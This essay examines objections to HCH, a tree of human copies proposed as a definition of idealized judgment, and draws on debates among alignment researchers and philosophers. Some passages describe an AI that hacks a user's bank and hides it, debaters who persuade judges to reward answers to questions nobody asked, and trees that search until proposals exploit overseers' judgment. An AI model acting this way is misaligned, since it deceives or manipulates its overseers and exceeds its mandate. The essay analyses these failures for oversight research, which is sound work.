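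### Knowledge that no single copy holds

Christiano agreed that it was an open question whether a large group of short-lived people could divide up the knowledge that a scientist keeps in one head. In an exchange with other researchers, he described how they might try. For example, if a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies two conditions, A and B, one copy can be responsible for A and another for B, while a third reasons about the theory and consults them when necessary.

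For general relativity, one copy might check whether a proposed theory agrees with Newton's law when gravity is weak. Another might check whether its equations keep the same form in all coordinate systems. The copy comparing proposals wouldn't need to know how to do either check. But someone would still have to come up with the proposals and the two conditions to check.

Yudkowsky raised calculus as an example, and Christiano replied that people can easily distribute anything they can formalize. In his view, intuition lets someone quickly reach a conclusion that they could reach slowly by following formal rules. A fluent student sees which substitution will simplify an integral, while copies who aren't fluent can try every standard substitution and check the results. This process can be slow in the tree, and in iterated amplification a neural network could then learn to give the same answers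 quickly.

This answer works well for much of calculus, and the history of physics partly supports it. Few people could use Michael Faraday's ideas about electric and magnetic fields until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. But Maxwell spent about a decade on that work, and he had to understand Faraday's ideas before he could formalize them. Christiano's argument addresses how people use a formal theory, but not whether someone with only one day could create one.

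Christiano again relied on search to explain how copies could produce sudden creative insights. They might generate proposals, even at random. He thought the more important question was whether other copies could reliably recognize a good one.

Another participant in the exchange expected the most interesting scientific problems to involve a large amount of information that nobody can compress very well. A scientist might spend a week digesting what others have done, then vanish and be replaced by a colleague who spends another week digesting the same work. The alchemist's students get stuck in the same way. Christiano asked for a specific piece of modern science that a group of short-lived people couldn't divide among themselves.

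Christiano also conceded to Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment who is fairly sceptical of HCH, that the copies would have to rebuild some skills from scratch and might need new observations to do it. These are skills that a person learns through years of practice and that work only on inputs like the ones they practised on. For example, a radiologist may spot a tumour in a whole scan but do no better than anyone else with written descriptions of small patches of it. If the tree divides the task into patches, it loses her skill.

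He didn't think this was fatal. He wanted the tree to find a good way of responding to evidence, and he accepted losing the facts a person had absorbed because the tree could relearn them from data. His main concern was whether someone who had never practised the skill could still reach any level of sophistication by consulting enough copies.

The concession is a bigger problem if HCH is supposed to define considered judgment. A judge may be able to sense whether a witness is lying only if she watches the whole testimony. That sense is still part of her judgment, and she would presumably use it if she reflected for a long time. A tree that has to discard it might reach an excellent verdict, but it would leave out some of what the judge knows.

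### Ramanujan's street puzzle

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu chose a mathematician as his hard case, even though mathematics ought to suit the tree because different copies can check different steps of a proof. Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results before he died in 1920, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. He credited his ability to his family goddess and said he saw scrolls of mathematics in visions.

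Zhu asked whether HCH could "epistemically dominate" an AI system that found theorems the way Ramanujan did, which roughly means knowing everything the system knows. He did not doubt that people can verify such results by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, but he saw no reason to think the same method would reproduce the intuitions behind them. He knew of no later mathematician who reasoned like Ramanujan.

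One of Zhu's examples shows the difference. A friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right. The street has from 50 to 500 houses, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction with other fractions nested inside it, that solved the puzzle for every length of street. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

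A tree can solve the puzzle without any such insight. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and the numbers to its right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The top copy can assign each possible value of *n* to a different copy, who works out the right-hand side and checks whether it is a perfect square. The copy with *n* = 288 gets 41,616, which is 204², so *x* is 204. This takes 451 copies a few minutes each.

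Ramanujan's general rule is harder to find, but search could probably find an equivalent one. If copies also check shorter streets, they get the values 1, 6, 35 and 204 for *x*. One copy might notice that each number is six times the previous number minus the one before that (6 × 35 − 6 = 204), and others could look for a proof. A search through simple patterns could find this one. But mathematicians took more than eighty years to find the theory that explains Ramanujan's mock theta functions, and copies searching for such a theory wouldn't know what kind of object to look for.

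A reply to Zhu suggested that HCH could take the AI system apart, find out how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. However, this might take too much computation. Christiano had assumed that if a tree with a budget of *N* could simulate a computation, a tree with a budget of *k* × *N* could acquire all the knowledge in it, for some fairly small number *k*. With *k* = 100, a system that took a million steps to simulate would take a hundred million to understand. The reply argued that the budget needed might grow much faster than that, because the copies might have to untangle an obscure algorithm and develop new theory to explain it. If it grew with the square of *N*, the same system would take a trillion steps.

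Another commenter proposed that the copies could reject any computation they couldn't understand within the budget. They would then have to reject a machine Ramanujan even if its theorems were true.

Someone else in the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubted that Ramanujan was such a special case. They argued that his thinking was not entirely different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a process that can imitate today's winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, should be able to imitate him too. This may be right about Ramanujan, but it broadens the problem, because Fields medallists also trained for decades and Zhu had already said he had no reason to expect the tree to reproduce their intuitions.

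### Bureaucracies

John Wentworth thought ordinary companies already show how badly people divide up mental work, so there was no need to look at geniuses. He developed his comparison between HCH and an infinite bureaucracy in a 2022 post, which he described as an uncharitable rant that he didn't fully endorse on reflection. He wrote that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, but the results are still poor. Coordination is difficult, and so is defining a task clearly enough to hand to somebody else. He cited Ought's experiments with relays of programmers as further evidence.

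Wentworth accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But HCH requires the copies to split every piece that is still too large, and a single piece that people can't split without losing something important could ruin the answer.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams gave an example of work that might not divide among short-lived copies. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, or a problem with a chip goes away when somebody realizes that the team slightly misunderstood the customer's needs. Nobody can assign these discoveries in advance, because they depend on someone knowing about lasers, algorithms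 and customers at the same time. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time.

In terms of the alchemist's calculation, the engineer was saying that *f* is large. This seems to me the most useful evidence in the dispute about companies, because it would still apply if everyone on the team were honest, friendly and unpaid.

Other commenters pointed to successful companies. One said that nearly all the start-ups from the investment programme Y Combinator that reached a value of $100 million had more than a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that a group of a hundred can always match one person by letting one member do the whole job, so the relevant test is whether the group succeeds when no member does a large share.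 Companies rarely provide that test because their employees stay for years and learn the business, so their success is little evidence of what people could do with one day each.

### Aligned copies and free labour

Wei Dai questioned whether evidence about bureaucracies transfers to HCH. Real colleagues have different interests, and they are expensive. Economists explain many features of companies and markets by assuming that people want different things, and without that assumption most of the inefficiencies in their models disappear. Copies of one person share their aims, and an unlimited tree can add coordinators for free, so he asked why these advantages wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organizations.

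Wentworth answered that he had seen serious coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal. Prices, for example, show people what things cost as well as stopping them from cheating. Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed to charge a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home, and most of the negotiation stopped. They had already trusted each other, but hadn't known how much each activity mattered to the others.

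Wei Dai was not worried about the effort of finding such things out, since the tree has labour to spare. That is a fair reply about coordination, but it doesn't solve the learning problem. An extra coordinator also has only one day, and has to spend part of it finding out what there is to coordinate. If one person needs to know about both a laser problem and an algorithm, adding a thousand people who each have half the information doesn't help.

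Rohin Shah listed several other differences between HCH and a bureaucracy. Two of them are that bureaucrats often don't share their organization's goals, and that the rest of the world imposes rules on large organizations that small teams can ignore. A tree of copies might avoid both problems, but neither has much to do with how fast a newcomer learns.

He also argued that the number of copies matters. After a hundred rounds of iterated amplification, with two questions per copy, the trained system approximates 2¹⁰⁰ agents, who could use strategies that no human organization has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one would need a reason to expect this trend to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group of copies already does a little better than one copy. Adding copies lets the group search through more proposals,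 but it doesn't help any individual copy learn faster.

Shah's remaining point, which does bear on learning, is that a company has to train every employee in its way of working, while developers who use the same AI model throughout the tree have to prepare it only once. They can therefore use a much more elaborate system for dividing questions and writing reports. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depended on it, people should make it central to their proposals and test it.

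Hugh could even study calculus for five years before anyone copies him, and all 1,111,111,111 copies would then start the day fluent in it. This answers cousin_it's objection as stated. The top copy could also be a team, as another commenter suggested, with different experts at different levels. But preparation covers only what somebody already knows how to teach. Einstein needed a kind of geometry that he hadn't mastered when he began, and when a tree is working on an unsolved problem, nobody can know in advance which five years of study Hugh will need.

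Before Ought ran its relays, Shah himself predicted that ten-minute turns would cause trouble, because it is hard to explain things even "between two copies of me" when one knows the answer and the other doesn't. He would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty minutes. Both copies in his example want the same thing, so the difficulty he describes is entirely about learning.

### From a bureaucracy to a society

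Shah expected a group of his own copies to do much better than one of them alone, provided they had time to learn and adapt a way of working together. In response, Wentworth imagined a tree of his own copies and said they would probably refuse to take part. He was more hopeful about a simulated society of John Wentworths, which he expected to form small in-person teams, discuss ideas on forums, offer rewards for solving problems and hire each other as contractors. He added that most people probably think a society of themselves would work unusually well, and that most of them are probably wrong.

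Another participant replied that strong HCH can support something like this society if the copies reliably handle the pointers that let them contact each other. A copy who doesn't understand a step in a proof can question the copy who wrote it, and a copy working on a laser can contact the one working on the algorithm.

The alchemist similarly imagines editors who rewrite each master's book so that students learn twice as fast, which raises the limit from 700 years to 1,400. A copy who can question an author should also learn faster than one who can only read. But with one-day lives, doubling *r* from 10 to 20 only raises the limit from ten days to twenty. Pointers may help more by reducing *f*, since a copy who can find the right specialist needs to learn less.

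Memory could make a larger difference, because copies in strong HCH remember earlier exchanges. If the time limit applies to each exchange rather than to the copy's whole life, one copy could work on calculus for a day, receive a follow-up question, work for another day, and continue like this for ten years, becoming fluent the way people ordinarily do.

That would solve the learning problem by bringing back a person who thinks for a long time. A real person could still do each day's work, but only if they remembered all the days before it. Developers who wanted an example of the last day's work would have to wait ten years for someone to live through the earlier days, a delay that one-day copies were meant to avoid.

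## The objection that the tree's answer may not be the person's own

Suppose the copies find a way around their time limit and HCH becomes more capable than any expert. The person it is modelled on might, after long reflection, still reject its answers, even if every copy was honest and wanted what that person wanted.

### Only people

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks HCH would probably remain aligned with the person because it contains nothing except people. He contrasts it with training an AI system to give answers that a human judge approves of. Nobody knows what a system that was perfect at winning approval would do, and it might fool the judge. A system that perfectly imitated a person who can consult that system would be HCH, so one can at least ask who is in it and how they would interact. If the copies will follow an instruction not to run dangerous computations, Hubinger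 sees a strong case that the whole group will try to do what the person wants, though he accepts that they would make honest mistakes.

The instruction matters because one of Christiano's techniques is to run a long computer program by having each copy carry out a single step. If the program is an AI system with its own goals, a billion copies each carry out one harmless step, and the top copy receives an answer that serves the program's goals.

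A commenter replied that human society also consists only of people, yet it often does things that no intelligent person would choose to do. A bank can collapse because each depositor sensibly withdraws their savings before the others do. Copies of one person should avoid a bank run, since it depends on depositors looking after their own money. To support the reply, the commenter needs an example in which people with the same aims still produce a result that none of them would choose.

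Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside receive fluent replies. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand it, but the person inside would have no influence over its replies. If the room ordered dinner, the person couldn't ask for their favourite dish, because they wouldn't know dinner was being ordered. In the same way, a kind person can apply their kindness only to things they understand, and a copy in a large tree may understand very little of what the tree is doing.

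Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he replied that bad aims come from some process in the system that searches hard for the wrong thing, so he wants to combine the copies in ways that add ability without adding such a process. Yudkowsky described one that would be hard to keep out. A very large tree could generate huge numbers of proposals and keep whichever ones the copies rated most highly, until it found proposals that exploited weaknesses in the copies' judgment. Christiano accepted that this would undermine his plan. The concession is awkward because he also relies on searching through proposals to explain how the tree could solve problems that nobody knows how to split.

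Wei Dai raised a different objection to Hubinger's argument. Developers could make HCH safe by telling the copies to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so claiming that HCH is aligned means little without also saying how much it can do. Hubinger agreed and said he had meant that careful instructions are more likely to make HCH uncompetitive than to leave it unaligned.

That is a reasonable position on building a useful system, but it makes HCH worse as a definition. Under one proposed rulebook, copies would respond to political questions by saying they can't safely answer, in case an ideological argument converts them. Wei Dai objected that HCH then couldn't help anyone make moral or social progress. Someone deciding how to vote can still reach a considered judgment, but HCH would return an error message instead of that judgment.

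One person thinking for thousands of years could also carry out a program by hand without understanding it, or search through proposals until one fooled them. But they would have time to stop and work out what the program was doing, while a copy in the tree who sees only one step of it has no way to find out.

### Messages that win on the way up

John Wentworth thinks a tree can go wrong without anyone running a strange program. He imagines a copy far down who ignores the question, reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument. The copy above finds the argument compelling and passes it on, and so does the next. A huge tree will produce many such messages. Copies higher up have to choose between them, so the messages that reach the top are the ones the copies most want to pass on, whether or not they are true.

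Small differences in appeal compound over many levels. In the ten-level tree that cousin_it described, a message from the lowest level must pass nine readers, counting the top copy. If each reader passes on a dull but accurate warning half the time, its chance of becoming the tree's answer is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. If each reader passes on an exciting false alarm 90% of the time, its chance is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which is roughly 200 times as high. False alarms may be rare, but the lowest level has a billion copies, so a mistake that one copy in ten million makes will happen there about a hundred times.

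This can all happen without dishonesty, though Wentworth expects some ordinary human habits to make it worse. People tend to unintentionally leave out evidence against their own conclusions, and a report that states no doubts is easier to pass on. The answer *V*, which copies itself through the whole tree, would be the extreme case.

One reply is that sensible copies would know about this danger. Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for it, but he wasn't confident that they would succeed. He was more hopeful about copies who could run experiments, because they could check their ideas against reality. Experiments help with claims about engineering, but they can't similarly test a stirring argument about what someone ought to value.

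Another idea is to have a second group of copies read the first group's work and remove any copy that seems to have been led astray. This roughly doubles the number of copies. Christiano's intuition is that deliberate checking should become more effective relative to accidental persuasion as the tree grows, because only the checkers are pursuing a goal. However, the checkers are still copies of the same person, so an argument that appeals to the first group will probably appeal to them too.

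Rohin Shah thought this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he didn't think real-world evidence showed that it would make teams of agents useless on its own. That seems right, because the figures above depend entirely on how often careful readers would pass on each kind of message, and nobody has measured that for people working in a tree.

Ideas also compete inside one mind. A person can spend years on a theory because it's exciting, and Wentworth thinks similar selection already does serious damage to our civilization. But someone who investigates an alarm and finds it false will remember that the next day. In a tree, each reader sees the message for the first time, usually without the evidence its author had, and a copy in another branch who found it false can't warn them. The tree partly compensates for this because it can always show a bad argument to someone new, whereas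 a long-lived person who has accepted one may never look at it again. The greater danger for the tree comes from the summaries, because readers have to judge a conclusion partly by how convincing it sounds.

### An answer to a different question

The copy who interrupts with urgent news might be right. Joe Collman considers this possibility in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* (2021), which is about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge chooses the winner.

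In Collman's example, a judge is told to select the better answer to the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that choosing his response would do the most good. A judge who cares mainly about consequences has a reason to choose Bob, because the choice trains the system and rewarding Bob will bring more information of this kind. Collman compares the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked two advisers when to have lunch. If one suggests one o'clock and the other points out the fire, very few people would reward the first.

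Collman argues that Bob doesn't have to deceive the judge, who can believe only true things, know that 2 + 2 = 4, and still choose Bob's response. He expects this to start happening once a system is better than its users at working out what they should ask next, because it can then often find something more valuable to tell them than the answer they wanted.

In a discussion of HCH, another commenter imagined that a person could save the world only by writing "42". Asked for the capital of France, that person would write "42", and so would a faithful copy. In a less dramatic case, an accurate answer to the question might improve the world by some amount, while answering a better question would improve it a thousand times as much. The commenter expected an aligned tree to answer the better question. The way the person answers questions in everyday life doesn't show how they would answer in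 the tree, where they have far more resources, because people with a trillion dollars may do things they would never have done before.

Collman considered several ways to keep the judge to the question:

- The judge could be someone who follows rules whatever the consequences. But the debaters might talk them out of it, and few people would want a powerful system to share the values of someone who goes on discussing lunch during a fire.
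- The system could offer only fixed choices, such as yes or no. Collman thinks this mostly works in practice, but the system then can't explain that a question rests on a misunderstanding.
- The judge could reward the direct answer and ask for the important information later. Collman replies that delay is costly. By his own very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars permanently out of reach every second.

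That last reply would persuade only a very ambitious altruist. The expansion of the universe probably wouldn't make Cotra's copies abandon their search for a house. The argument therefore depends heavily on whose copies are in the tree. Collman was less sure how it applied to HCH, because developers might amplify an obedient assistant rather than an ordinary person with their own plans.

One reader asked why a rational judge would choose Bob if doing so was bad overall. Collman answered that choosing Bob would sometimes be right, which was part of the problem. If a well-meaning system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, users can't easily tell when it does so because something manipulated it.

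One person who reflected for ten thousand years and could send back a single page might also be tempted to use it for a cure for cancer. The problem comes from defining a person's judgment by what they *write*, since they may reach a good conclusion and decide not to report it. Christiano's 2012 proposal has the same weakness because it also relies on a report. Long reflection therefore has no advantage over HCH here, except that in HCH the temptation recurs at every level. A copy at the bottom who is asked for crime figures may not be able to tell how much the figures matter to the copy above, and could wrongly decide that something else matters more.

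### Copies who see too little

Developers could limit both problems by making messages very short. A manifesto might convert a careful reader, but it's hard to see how a few words could. Christiano has estimated that messages are guaranteed to be safe up to about six common English words. That limit would stop a copy from passing a persuasive speech up the tree, but it would also leave little room for a long, useful answer, such as a cure for cancer.

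Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that such limits would also remove much of what makes a human worth copying. A skilled translator, like the radiologist who needs to see a whole scan, relies on knowledge they can't put into words and can use only when they see a sentence in context.

Wei Dai worries that values may work this way too. Suppose someone asks HCH how to divide their father's estate with a sister who gave up her job to nurse him for ten years. Hearing the whole story, they might feel at once that an equal split would be unfair, without being able to state a rule. A copy of them who receives only the question "Should siblings split an inheritance equally?" will probably say yes. A copy higher up the tree could mention the nursing, but only if they realized it mattered, and much of a person's moral sense consists of noticing such things.

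Language causes similar trouble, because many sentences are ambiguous and a reader with little context often doesn't notice. Wei Dai therefore expected the copies to take requests too literally without realizing it. He also tried to describe what he does when he wants to help someone. He forms a picture of the person, uses it to work out what they mean, and looks for an action that balances their request against their values and keeps them in control. He couldn't fully explain how he does any of these steps, so he couldn't break them into instructions for copies who each see one piece.

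Christiano described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and he hoped it could relearn what was lost from outside sources, including other people. Wei Dai replied that the same problem arises when the system consults those people. If it gives an outside person large chunks of information, it may corrupt them with a bad argument, and if it uses small chunks, it loses the same information as before.

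Christiano's main defence was that misunderstanding someone is different from working against them. Wei Dai had imagined asking an AI system to make some money and finding that it had hacked into his bank without knowing that this was against his morals. Christiano called this incompetence. The system would be working against its user if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would object. He thought developers had a better chance of preventing that, since it requires the system to do something active. They could also phrase questions more carefully. For example, a copy that asks for the fastest way to make toast should ask for the method's pros and cons at the same time, so that any harm comes up before anyone chooses it.

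This works fairly well for an assistant, because the user can notice a mistake and correct it. But the brother dividing the estate can't correct HCH if it *defines* what he wants.

Wei Dai asked why Christiano would call such a system unaligned but call the person aligned, when the person might make the same mistakes if they ran for long enough. Christiano replied that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned. He thereby concedes that the system and the person can differ, and here the person has the advantage. Someone who thinks about the inheritance for a hundred years can keep the whole story in view, so they don't lose access to their own moral sense by dividing the story up.

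The size of the problem depends on how tightly the copies are limited. Christiano's original limits of a few days and a gigabyte are more than enough to cover one family's history. The brother's copies would go wrong in this way mainly if developers shortened the messages to protect the copies from persuasion. A commenter on Wei Dai's post wasn't sure that any limit would leave the copies both informed enough to be competent and restricted enough to keep their good intentions.

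### Mistakes that every copy makes

Wei Dai also worries that people are bad at philosophy, and that copies of one person are bad at it in the same way. This problem would remain even if every copy saw everything.

Wei Dai's example is Newcomb's problem. A machine that is very good at predicting people has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take the open box beside it, which contains a thousand dollars. Most professional decision theorists, he says, would take both, since their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. He thinks they are wrong, because people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. If he is right, a tree of professional decision theorists would probably recommend the wrong choice, and support it with an enormous amount of argument. Whoever is right, the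 example shows that intelligent people can study a question for decades and stay divided, and that HCH's answer could depend on which of them the developers had copied.

He also mentioned overconfidence about morality, and asked how future historians would explain why HCH had been a good target "despite human reasoning being apparently very unreliable". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that when people check the work of AI models more capable than themselves, their biases can cause systematic errors. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, could be especially damaging in a tree. If the top copy already thinks a policy is good, it may ask the copies below about the benefits and forget to ask about the costs. Even if they answer honestly, the top copy will receive a long, accurate report that omits the costs.

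Agreement among copies is also weak evidence, because repeated checks catch independent slips but not shared beliefs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar problem in using AI systems to do alignment research. Systems that share training data and internal parameters may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do, and people who combine their results could become overconfident even when each result is correct. A post of the same title adds that existing methods for supervising AI systems have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The copies in HCH share a whole life's experience, so the warning applies at least as strongly to them.

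Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving address errors of this kind in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They picture a large computation as a tree in which a human, *H*, answers the questions at the lowest level. *H* may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A procedure, *M*, determines when to consult *H* and how to use the replies. They assume that the combination, *M*(*H*), is safe. *M* can deal with random variation by repeating a question enough times, but the assumption also requires *M*(*H*) to be safe when *H* is systematically wrong.

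In an exchange with Wei Dai, Irving suggested that a system could at least detect when it had left the range of questions that people usually get right, and report that it was uncertain. He compared this to Newtonian physics. Physicists knew the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory long before they had a better one, so they could have refused to apply it elsewhere. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could mark the limits of a philosophical theory so clearly. Irving was more optimistic, though not very confident, and admitted that there would be questions the system couldn't help with. For someone using HCH as a definition, these would include many of the questions they most wanted to ask.

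A single person would begin with the same errors, so these errors don't count against treating the tree as equivalent to long reflection. The comparison depends on how well each can correct them. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He accepted this limit because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even when each has only a short time. But a person who gives up a mistaken belief after ten years can go on thinking without it, whereas every new copy starts with the belief again, and somebody has to argue them out of it before their time runs out.

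Wei Dai worries that people who accept a bad philosophical argument are very hard to talk out of it, so their conclusions depend on which arguments they happened to hear first. Someone who has defended one answer to Newcomb's problem for forty years is unlikely to consider the other fairly. One advantage of the tree is that a hundred copies who haven't yet taken a side can each start with a different argument, and we can see how many reach the same answer.

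## The objection that there is no single idealized judgment to approximate

Suppose a hundred copies of Hugh each spend a few days considering how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now. Sixty reach one answer and forty reach another. If reflection leads to one right answer for Hugh, at least forty of them made a mistake. But perhaps none of them did, because Hugh's values may not settle the question. What he would conclude "on reflection" would then depend on how he happens to reflect, and HCH would have nothing definite to approximate.

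### What a better version of someone would want

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this doubt about idealizing subjectivism, a form of reflective idealization that he has been inclined to accept. On this view, something is valuable for a person because they would want or endorse it after some procedure had improved their thinking, not because the improved person would detect a value that was already there. Anyone who uses HCH to define what Hugh should value holds a version of this view, with the tree as the procedure.

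The view is attractive because people make mistakes about what they want. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. He also imagines someone with three beliefs that can't all be true: that it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. Learning one fact would correct the first man's mistake, but the second person already has the relevant facts, so the idealization procedure has to determine which belief to drop. Carlsmith suspects that idealization sounds plausible partly because people are thinking of cases like the robot, when it would mostly have to resolve conflicts like the one about the suit.

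Hugh, like any human, has no written goal to check against, and on this view his values are whatever the procedure finally produces, so nobody can require the procedure to preserve them. A machine with "maximize paperclips" written in its code would not have this problem, because anyone could make it smarter and check that the line was still there.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines running a computation that the original Carlsmith can't understand. The original would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the enhanced version tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether the enhanced version has found something precious or has simply become alien.

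He makes the same point with a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether his ideal self would have read the novel. He now considers it brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had helped him see more clearly.

### Choosing the procedure

Giving the person every relevant fact would not settle which procedure is right. They would still have to decide how to weigh one value against another, and the result may depend on the order in which they learn the facts.

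Another option is to use whichever procedure Hugh favours now. But he may be as torn about methods as he is about future people. This option also makes his present opinion about methods impossible to criticize, although people do criticize such opinions in practice. For example, someone may abandon a way of reasoning they like when they learn that it would make them give up something they cherish.

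That leaves the procedure Hugh would choose if he were already idealized, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. The weaker requirement that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it is far too easy to satisfy, because someone whom a machine has brainwashed into loving paperclips will be glad that it did. It resembles Christiano's condition *J* = R[*J*], which can also have many solutions.

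Any procedure also seems open to improvement. Carlsmith considers defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks. HCH avoids part of this problem because the tree can have infinitely many levels. But Christiano can't also remove the time limit, because that would bring back the immortal thinker he wanted to replace.

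### An advisor who has lived every life

Philosophers had already argued about similar problems in ideal-advisor theories, which say that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would advise. The theories refer to the informed version's advice rather than its own desires because the two versions have different needs. An essay that crazy88 co-wrote in 2013 gives the example of a person who wants to see a film. The person ought to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self has no desire to look it up because that self already knows.

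Norlin's (1995) review of a paper by Connie Rosati explains two objections she made to these theories that year. For example, a tactless woman might keep pointing out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her advisor needs empathy that she lacks. The advisor will then care about the friends' feelings, but the woman may see no reason to care what the advisor cares about. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

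Rosati also doubted that the advisor could exist. To compare a life of close attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor must appreciate each life as the person living it would, and each requires a different kind of person. An advisor who could become either kind would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati only shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require *all* the information about a person's options. She might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also complains that the theories reduce a person to their current motivations and so ignore their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that these ideals are among a person's motivations.

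HCH closely matches Norlin's suggestion. Every copy has Hugh's mind and can understand only what he can, so no individual copy resembles the galaxy-sized Carlsmith. But no copy can find out what it is like to live a life that lasts longer than a few days.

David Sobel had raised related objections in 1994. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he recalls his point that some experiences exclude others. Someone who has had many first kisses in order to compare them can't experience the next one as a first kiss. An advisor might avoid this by living each possible life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane.

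He also worried that because a person's outlook changes with age, there will be many ideal advisors, who may disagree. Another worry was that an advisor accustomed to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The essay by crazy88 and a co-author proposes a parliament in reply. A computer would simulate versions of the person who start at different ages and develop along different paths, and some of them would then vote and trade with each other. Nobody has to live every life, and advisors who disagree can still reach a decision. But someone has to choose the members, and if most possible lives would drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. The essay accepts that the parliament may fail as a definition of value, but defends it as a way for an AI system to make a good enough estimate.

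The parliament doesn't remove the worry that an idealized advisor might judge us better off dead. A commenter suggested that this worry comes from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An advisor used to a perfect life would see an ordinary one as an enormous loss, so we would have to correct for that tendency before taking the advice.

HCH resembles the version with amnesia but leaves out the final step. Each copy starts with the same memories, so a hundred copies can each encounter an idea for the first time, and no copy has to remember all hundred encounters. The top copy reads their reports instead. Reading a report is a poor substitute for an experience such as a first kiss, but it may be good enough for comparing two policies on nuclear waste.

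The problem of many advisors remains, because HCH copies Hugh as he is on one day. He may care little about people in the distant future at 25, when he has no children, but care a great deal at 45, when he has two daughters. The older Hugh isn't automatically the better judge, since he could change his mind again by 70.

### Why fix the watch?

David Enoch asked why anyone who grounds value in people's attitudes should want to improve those attitudes. In a passage Sobel quotes, he compares them to a watch. Replacing a weak battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a weak battery would also be right. Similarly, if Hugh's attitudes determine what is valuable for him, it isn't clear what improved attitudes would be more accurate about.

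Sobel answers that what improves someone's information depends on facts about the *options*, which don't have to include which option is best. His example is a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps give the person an accurate impression of each flavour, and the testers don't need a view about which one the person ought to like. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants a marriage that isn't available. If she were informed, her desires would more truly be for the things they seem to be for.

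Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel notes that Enoch's original paper had already exempted from its argument anyone who admits to revising the ordinary idea of value rather than claiming to describe it. Christiano could use this exception, since he offered HCH as the best specification he had, not as an account of what people mean by "good".

Sobel's answer is persuasive about ice cream, but it justifies only some features of HCH. It justifies having copies investigate how a policy would affect people a century from now, because they give Hugh a more accurate picture of what he is choosing. Once the picture is accurate, it doesn't justify a limit of five days rather than one, or telling copies to distrust emotional arguments. Christiano could dismiss a tree of four-year-olds because its answers about political economy would be factually wrong.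 He can't choose this way between two trees of adults that agree on all the facts but disagree about the importance of future people.

### Settings that change the answer

Small differences in the answer to this question have large effects. Suppose one version of HCH concludes that a person's importance should fall by 1% for each year that separates them from us, and another concludes that it should fall by 0.1%. If the yearly rate is *r*, someone who lives *n* years from now has a weight of

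(1 − *r*)^*n*.

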